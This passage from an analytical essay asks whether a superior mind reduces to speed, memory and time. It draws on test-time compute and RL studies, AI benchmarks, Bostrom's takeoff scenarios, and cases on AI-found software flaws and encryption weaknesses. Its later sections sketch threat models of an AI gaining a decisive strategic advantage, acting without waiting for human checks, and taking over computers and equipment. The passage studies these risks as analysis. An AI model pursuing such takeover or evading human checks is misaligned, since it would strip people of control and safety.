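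If the larger model were only a faster version of the smaller one, how well extra time made up for the smaller model's weakness wouldn't depend so much on the difficulty of the question. A defender of the reduction claim can rightly say that 258 times the usual effort is still very little, but the best way to spend the time also varied with difficulty. Revision worked best on easy questions, while hard ones needed a mixture of revision and fresh starts. Choosing the right mixture for each level of difficulty gave the same results as simple repetition with as little as a quarter of the computation, so knowing how to use time made up for having less of it.

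### Does reinforcement learning only make models faster?

Developers now improve models' reasoning with a form of reinforcement learning in which models attempt problems whose final answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The trained models solve many more problems on the first attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they can solve anything new, or only need fewer attempts to solve what the original "base" models could already solve.

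In maths, programming and questions about images, models did better with one attempt after this training than before it, but the base models caught up and moved ahead after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score for a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts.

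Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes models find solutions more efficiently and gives them no new ability to reason. But a model trained by distillation, which means learning from solutions that a stronger model has written, still performed well above its base model however many attempts both had. In terms of the reduction claim, the distilled model had received a better program from the stronger one.

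If the curves really cross, the training must have taken away some of the model's ability as well as making it faster. A model that was only faster would have done more work than the slower one at every point, so it would never fall behind. A crossing would therefore weaken the support that their result seems to give to the idea that a better reasoner is only a faster one.

One reply is that the base models were partly guessing. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and hundreds of attempts give it more chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and another AI model judged the reasoning correct. By that standard, a trained model with 32 billion weights outperformed the base model it was trained from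 at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain everything. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its lead on a recent programming test.

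Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that many of the published crossings were weaker evidence than they looked. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a limit on length cuts off more of them. A limit of about 8,000 word-pieces cut off 30.6 per cent of one base model's answers and 12.2 per cent of its trained version's. None of the nine public models Yang tested at the usual limits showed a crossing that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 word-pieces, two trained models with 1.5 billion weights did fall behind their base model, somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two trained models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss.

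Yang also looked at individual problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. No single speed factor can describe both changes, because the two problems had been equally hard for the base model.

The losses came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems on which a trained model had settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. Yang gave models the beginning of a correct solution, up to 4,096 word-pieces long, and they still got most of these problems wrong. More attempts don't help a model in this state. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation. If a model rarely solves a problem, training may commit it to a wrong approach before it has produced any correct solutions to learn from.

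This kind of training doesn't have to narrow what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which a teacher helps with problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability. It raised scores with both one attempt and 256 attempts in three families of models. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved, and suggests that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the model's limits. Most of the evidence is from models far smaller than the leading ones, so it's hard to say which effect dominates in the leading models.

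### Score against cost in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now treats a model's ability as something that varies with how much computation it may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models' success on hacking tasks rose steadily with their computing budgets. About 8 per cent of the tasks needed at least 10 million word-pieces, and some needed 50 million. AISI estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million word-pieces, succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours. Raising the budget to 50 million increased that task length to roughly fourteen hours.

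Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did. But a model that was only faster could also pull ahead for a while, so the test is whether the older model eventually reaches the same score. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that if new models were only more efficient, their curves of score against cost would be the old ones shifted towards lower cost. METR sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that would have been almost impossible for earlier ones at any cost.

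On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, so computation beyond that didn't help. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. The computer's output then serves as an outside check, revealing mistakes along the way as well as at the end.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for Jones's exchange rate in data on recent language models. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million word-pieces to reach 70 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, while models with ten times more training needed about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla gives the rate as roughly 25 to one, although these figures give about 14 to one. Both rates fall within an earlier estimate by Pablo Villalobos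 and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI that 10 to 100 times more computation on answers could save about a factor of ten in training.

Extra time makes up for a weaker model only up to a point, because scores levelled off in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. The comparison also mixes models from different developers and dates. A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with about nine times more computation and scored higher at every budget. On a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional word-piece as the smaller one did. On a test of conversations that require using tools, the smaller model gained more.

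ARC Prize, which runs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, publishes each model's score alongside its cost. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public with no training solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, while the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent, at $0.20 per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* covers a newer test, which puts models into small interactive worlds where they have to adapt. It notes that a model's score typically levels off as it reasons for longer.

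Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly with new models. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 led the test with 30.2 per cent and had solved five tasks that every earlier model had failed. ARC Prize runs the test in two kinds of setup. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other is adapted to each developer's models and also preserves a model's reasoning, so the model can reuse earlier work. If a model scores much higher in the adapted setup, what looked like a missing ability may have been a lack of memory. That would support the claim that the quality of a mind reduces to speed, memory and time.

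### People and agents with the same budget

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks with numerical scores, so success didn't depend on anyone's taste. People gained more than the agents did from longer time budgets. METR cites the study as an example of a pattern it still saw on most tasks in July 2026, in which agents' performance levels off sooner than people's as they get more time. In this pattern, agents do better than people on small time budgets but worse on large ones.

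Agents lead people at short time budgets but fall behind at longer ones. If speed were the only difference between them, agents would lead at every budget, so people must have some other advantage on these tasks. A defender of the reduction claim could again say that this advantage is memory, if "memory" includes learning from experience. An agent's weights don't change while it works, so it can rely only on its notes and whatever part of its record it can still read.

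*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) proposes measuring the budget at which people become better value than AI agents. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Its runs with agents were still preliminary, and The Decoder notes that the paper left out the newest models of the time. METR also says that the pattern, in which agents are better value on small budgets and people on larger ones, could change.

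Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that an agent's costs at first grow in line with a person's, because longer tasks take more work, and that extra computation brings diminishing returns only later. Better models reach that point later. On this view, the point where returns start to diminish is a better measure of an agent's ability than its speed before then.

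### From models to minds

None of these curves can refute a claim about unlimited time, because they all stop at a finite budget. A flat curve shows that the model, left to itself, isn't using the extra time in a way that leads to the answer. The answer may still be something the model could compute, since a language model with an external memory can in principle run any computation. The dispute about human minds is partly about whether people also reach a point where more time stops helping, and RE-Bench suggests that they reach it later than the agents of 2024 did.

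Ten thousand separate attempts are also a poor substitute for a long life, because a mathematician who fails on Monday remembers the attempt on Tuesday and can read a book or ask a colleague in between. Experiments with independent attempts therefore probably underestimate how much extra time would help a person. They may also understate the gap between minds, since the models in each comparison mostly had similar designs and learned from similar human writing. Jones's ratio of fifteen to one might not hold, even roughly, between our minds and one with a quite different design.

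The curves also depend on the choice of tasks, because researchers can draw them only where they can score the results. This favours problems with known answers, code that can be tested and tasks with a measurable speed. Researchers can't yet draw a curve for finding a new theory of consciousness, because nobody knows how to score the attempts.

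## Deadlines and strategic advantage

In a contest, a plan has to be ready by a deadline, which often depends on what the other side is doing. Unlimited time to think doesn't help someone whose rival has already moved.

### An hour, ten hours and 114 years

Suppose one mind needs an hour to work out a plan, and a rival with a slowdown factor of *k* needs *k* hours to work out a reply. At *k* = 10 the rival takes ten hours, which is fine if it has until tomorrow. At *k* = 1,000,000 it takes a million hours, or about 114 years. In general, if the faster mind takes time *t* and the deadline is *D* away, the slower mind is in time only if

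*k* × *t* ≤ *D*

For a one-hour plan, this gives the following limits.

| Time until the deadline | Largest *k* that is still in time |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 24 |
| 1 month | about 730 |
| 1 year | about 8,800 |
| 30 years | about 263,000 |

A rival with a *k* of a million misses every deadline in the table, and so does one with Aaronson's *k* of 10²⁰. A mind with McGinn's cognitive closure also misses them, because it would never think of the reply. All three rivals lose, even though their limitations are very different in principle.

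At *k* = 10, the faster mind can also make nine more plans while its rival is still working on a reply to the first. By the time that reply is ready, it may address a situation that no longer exists.

The formula is too pessimistic in some cases, because a reply can be much simpler than the plan it defeats. A burglar may spend a week working out how to get past a guard, but the owner can defeat the plan by bolting the door. The owner can also fit the bolt years in advance, so it works however slowly he thinks.

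### Bostrom's three takeoffs

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. Whether the first project to build a superintelligence would get such a lead depends partly on the length of the "takeoff", the period in which a machine goes from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

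Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next one. If a takeoff lasts a week, the leader will have superintelligence for about 25 weeks before the second project's takeoff begins. If a takeoff lasts twenty years, six months is a small lead, and other projects have plenty of time to copy or steal the leader's methods.

Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff would leave hardly any time for news to spread, let alone for anyone to respond. Outsiders could intervene beforehand if they suspected a project was getting close to a takeoff. In a moderate takeoff, laid-off workers could protest and governments could pass laws, but the upheaval might make a well-organised response harder, and small groups might gain far more influence than usual.

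He admits that nothing in history resembles a fast takeoff. The Industrial Revolution took decades or centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took even longer. He still considers a slow takeoff improbable, and his argument starts from a rough formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be low once a machine reaches human level. For example, an AI might read with the understanding of a ten-year-old but think much faster than an adult and have a better memory. It would know very little at first, but within a few weeks it would have read the whole Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent, even if nobody had improved its algorithms.

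This works only if the AI reaches human level before it has read much, as Bostrom says. Language models took in a huge amount of text while they were still poor at reasoning, so they have already used up much of this easy improvement. Other easy improvements might remain, such as better algorithms or more hardware. AI systems have so far overtaken people at one skill after another over several years, which looks more like a moderate takeoff than a fast one. But we can't infer from that how quickly a system would improve once it could do all the research itself.

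### Why "only faster" is little comfort

Even if the reduction claim is true and a superintelligence would only be a very fast person with a very good memory, that is little reason for relief. A rival that thinks exactly as we do, but a million times faster, could find in an hour a plan that would take us 114 years. A rival that thinks at our speed could also find it in an hour if it had a better method. The reduction claim is compatible with the first rival and implies that the second is not better in kind than we are. But if the plan takes effect next week, we lose to either rival, and we might never learn which kind of mind beat us.

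The fast rival wouldn't stay merely fast for long, either. It could spend its extra time learning, as the AI in the library does, and arrive at the contest with thousands of years of practice. A large enough speed advantage is therefore as dangerous as an advantage in quality, if only deadlines matter. ("Dangerous" here is about what a mind could do. What it would want to do is a separate question.)

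The condition "large enough" matters because, on problems where the work grows exponentially, a better method could win contests that no realistic speedup would.

The reduction claim would be of some use to a government if it were true, because a lead in speed and memory depends on chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure. If methods also matter, a rival could overtake everyone else without acquiring more machines. So if the claim is true, a dangerous lead might be easier to detect, but the claim gives no reason to think that nobody will have one.

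### Trials, factories and committees

Most plans involve more than thinking. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI capabilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks.

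Their argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They mean that people shouldn't think of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species, not that it will have little effect.

Factories also take time to build, and a faster mind still has to wait for the concrete to set. The next table adds a year of building work to the one-hour plan. The last column compares the total with the faster mind's total.

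| *k* | Thinking | Thinking and building | Times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 year and 1 hour | 1 |
| 10 | 10 hours | 1 year and 10 hours | 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 days | 1 year and 42 days | 1.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 115 years | 115 |

The year of building almost cancels a tenfold or even thousandfold speed advantage, but a millionfold advantage is still overwhelming. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest against a rival that is only moderately faster.

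The wait may also get shorter. Kapoor and his co-authors treat a bottleneck as the starting point of the analysis, asking, for example, whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests. A clever enough mind might also need fewer experiments because it chose them better.

A more serious difficulty is that delays don't affect attackers and defenders equally. A regulator can delay the release of a new medicine but can't delay a break-in. Bostrom observes that organisations run by people have to work on human timescales, and that includes the police, courts and standards committees that would have to respond to an attack. An attacker who needs only a computer therefore has an advantage if the defender has to wait for a committee.

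Another reason Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to this kind of advantage is the growing gap they see between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers by leading AI agents. Taking over the world would be a very open-ended task, with no automatic test to show whether the plan was working, so success in mathematics and programming may be a poor predictor of success at it. But Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly, so this evidence is reassuring only for now.

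### People with AI tools

Comparing a fast AI with a person who has only a pencil is unfair if the person can also use an AI. In Bostrom's terms, building a tool moves things from people's indirect reach into their direct reach. If both sides have equally good tools, *k* might be close to 1.

Building the tool or getting access to it takes time that the defender may not have. A defender whose tools are six months behind the attacker's may lose a contest that lasts a week.

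People also have to decide whether to trust what the tool produces. Suppose an AI finds a reply in an hour and a person then takes a week to check it. Together they take 169 hours, 169 times as long as an AI that acts without waiting for approval. Skipping the check would remove the delay, but then the AI would be the one competing, and the people could only hope that it is right and on their side. The delay largely disappears when a computer can check the work, as with proofs written in Lean.

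### Software flaws

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders this kind of tool. Security researchers and software companies use Anthropic's models to look for flaws in important programs, ideally before attackers find them.

By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 5,276 entries in Anthropic's public ledger that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Of these, 193 had yet to reach the software's maintainers, 4,866 had reached them but weren't marked as fixed, and 217 were marked as fixed.

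According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the total number of findings grew by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, with only fifteen more fixes. That is about 215 new findings a day and one fix every four days. At that rate, the maintainers would need almost fifty years to fix the 4,866 flaws they already know about.

The true repair rate is probably higher. Garrity has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed, so the ledger may be missing some repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Companies like Microsoft and Cisco also use the models to find flaws in their own products and fix them without announcing it.

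Even so, people are clearly the slow part. In October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000, because it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It then offered maintainers a tool for scanning their own software and sorting the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't security flaws and six were of low severity. If he had saved time by acting on every report without checking it, much of the work would have gone into fixing things that weren't security flaws.

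This fits the bottleneck argument very well, but the bottleneck is slowing down repairs, and it is harder to tell whether it also slows down attackers. So far, VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws, which is mildly reassuring. But a defender found and reported these flaws, and the figure doesn't cover flaws that attackers have found for themselves.

In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by Moody's, the credit-rating company, that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Suppose one attacker can turn a flaw into a working attack in an hour, and another is a thousand times slower and needs six weeks. With three months available, both succeed. The difference in speed would matter only if defenders patched flaws much faster, for example within a week, which would stop the slow attacker but not the fast one.

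### Replacing the internet's encryption

Banks, websites and messaging apps use encryption that is secure only while certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems, which should be hard even for a quantum computer. Governments and companies were already slowly moving to it. Earlier in 2026, an executive order had brought the US government's deadline for completing the move forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google was aiming for 2029, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

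On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government first, and they are keeping their methods secret.

On 2 December, US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new methods. Both statements make sense if a practical attack is some way off but replacing the encryption takes a long time. The NSA hasn't said which systems are affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), so outsiders can't estimate the gap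 between those two times.

The deadline for protecting some secrets may already have passed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital switches to the new encryption in 2030, and its patients' records have to stay private for thirty years. Anyone who copies a record just before the switch has until 2060 to break the old encryption. Switching sooner protects new records, but no upgrade can protect copies that have already been made.

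The old timetable also depended on the difficulty of building large quantum computers, which people expected to be the source of the danger. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography expert whom Tsai also quotes, infers from the NSA's wording that the new attack runs on ordinary computers. Neither company has confirmed this. If he is right, a mathematical discovery has made the attack possible without a new kind of machine.

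The case also supports the argument that people can use AI to defend themselves, because the companies' own models found the weaknesses and gave defenders time to act before anyone is known to have exploited them. The companies' response shows that organisations can speed up their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. But two AI companies can change their systems more easily than a power grid operator can. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

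The defenders were also lucky in who made the discovery. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third group could find them too, and their statement points out that "American labs are not the only research labs". A hostile group that found them first and kept quiet could have exploited them during the years set aside for the change, whether its AI was cleverer than everyone else's or only faster.

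Defenders may have to replace their encryption again. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic described no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Otto quotes a security company's advice to prepare for this by making encryption easy to replace. If each replacement takes four years and AI finds a serious weakness every two years, defenders will never catch up, however well they understand each weakness.

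### Short windows and long ones

The time available varies enormously from one contest to another.

| Contest | What sets the time limit | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a fast takeoff after it starts | The takeoff itself | Minutes to days |
| Attacking through a known flaw | How soon defenders install a repair | Often about three months |
| Replacing old encryption | How soon someone can break it | Unknown |
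| Reading a recorded message | How long the secret matters | Up to decades |
| Bringing a new drug to patients first | Clinical trials | Years |
| Proving a theorem | Nothing, except the race for credit | Unlimited |

In mathematics, a slowdown does little harm. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have been just as good if it had taken 88 years instead of 88 hours. Drug development has a time limit, but trials take up so much of the available time that a somewhat faster thinker gains little. In both cases, people usually have time to build better tools or learn from whoever got there first.

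Speed matters most when a plan consists almost entirely of thinking and takes effect through a computer, as in breaking into a network or trading shares. People can still prepare for such contests, as banks do with software that blocks suspicious payments in less than a second. But they have to guess in advance what the attack will look like, which is harder if the attacker is cleverer than they are.

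World domination would require winning some of the slow contests too. An AI that could break into any computer in an afternoon would still need power stations, factories and some way of dealing with armies. Building its own power stations and factories would take years, and people might notice and stop it in that time. It could move faster by taking over existing machines. Whether a lead in speed could become a decisive strategic advantage within days therefore depends largely on how much of the world's equipment a computer can control without human help.
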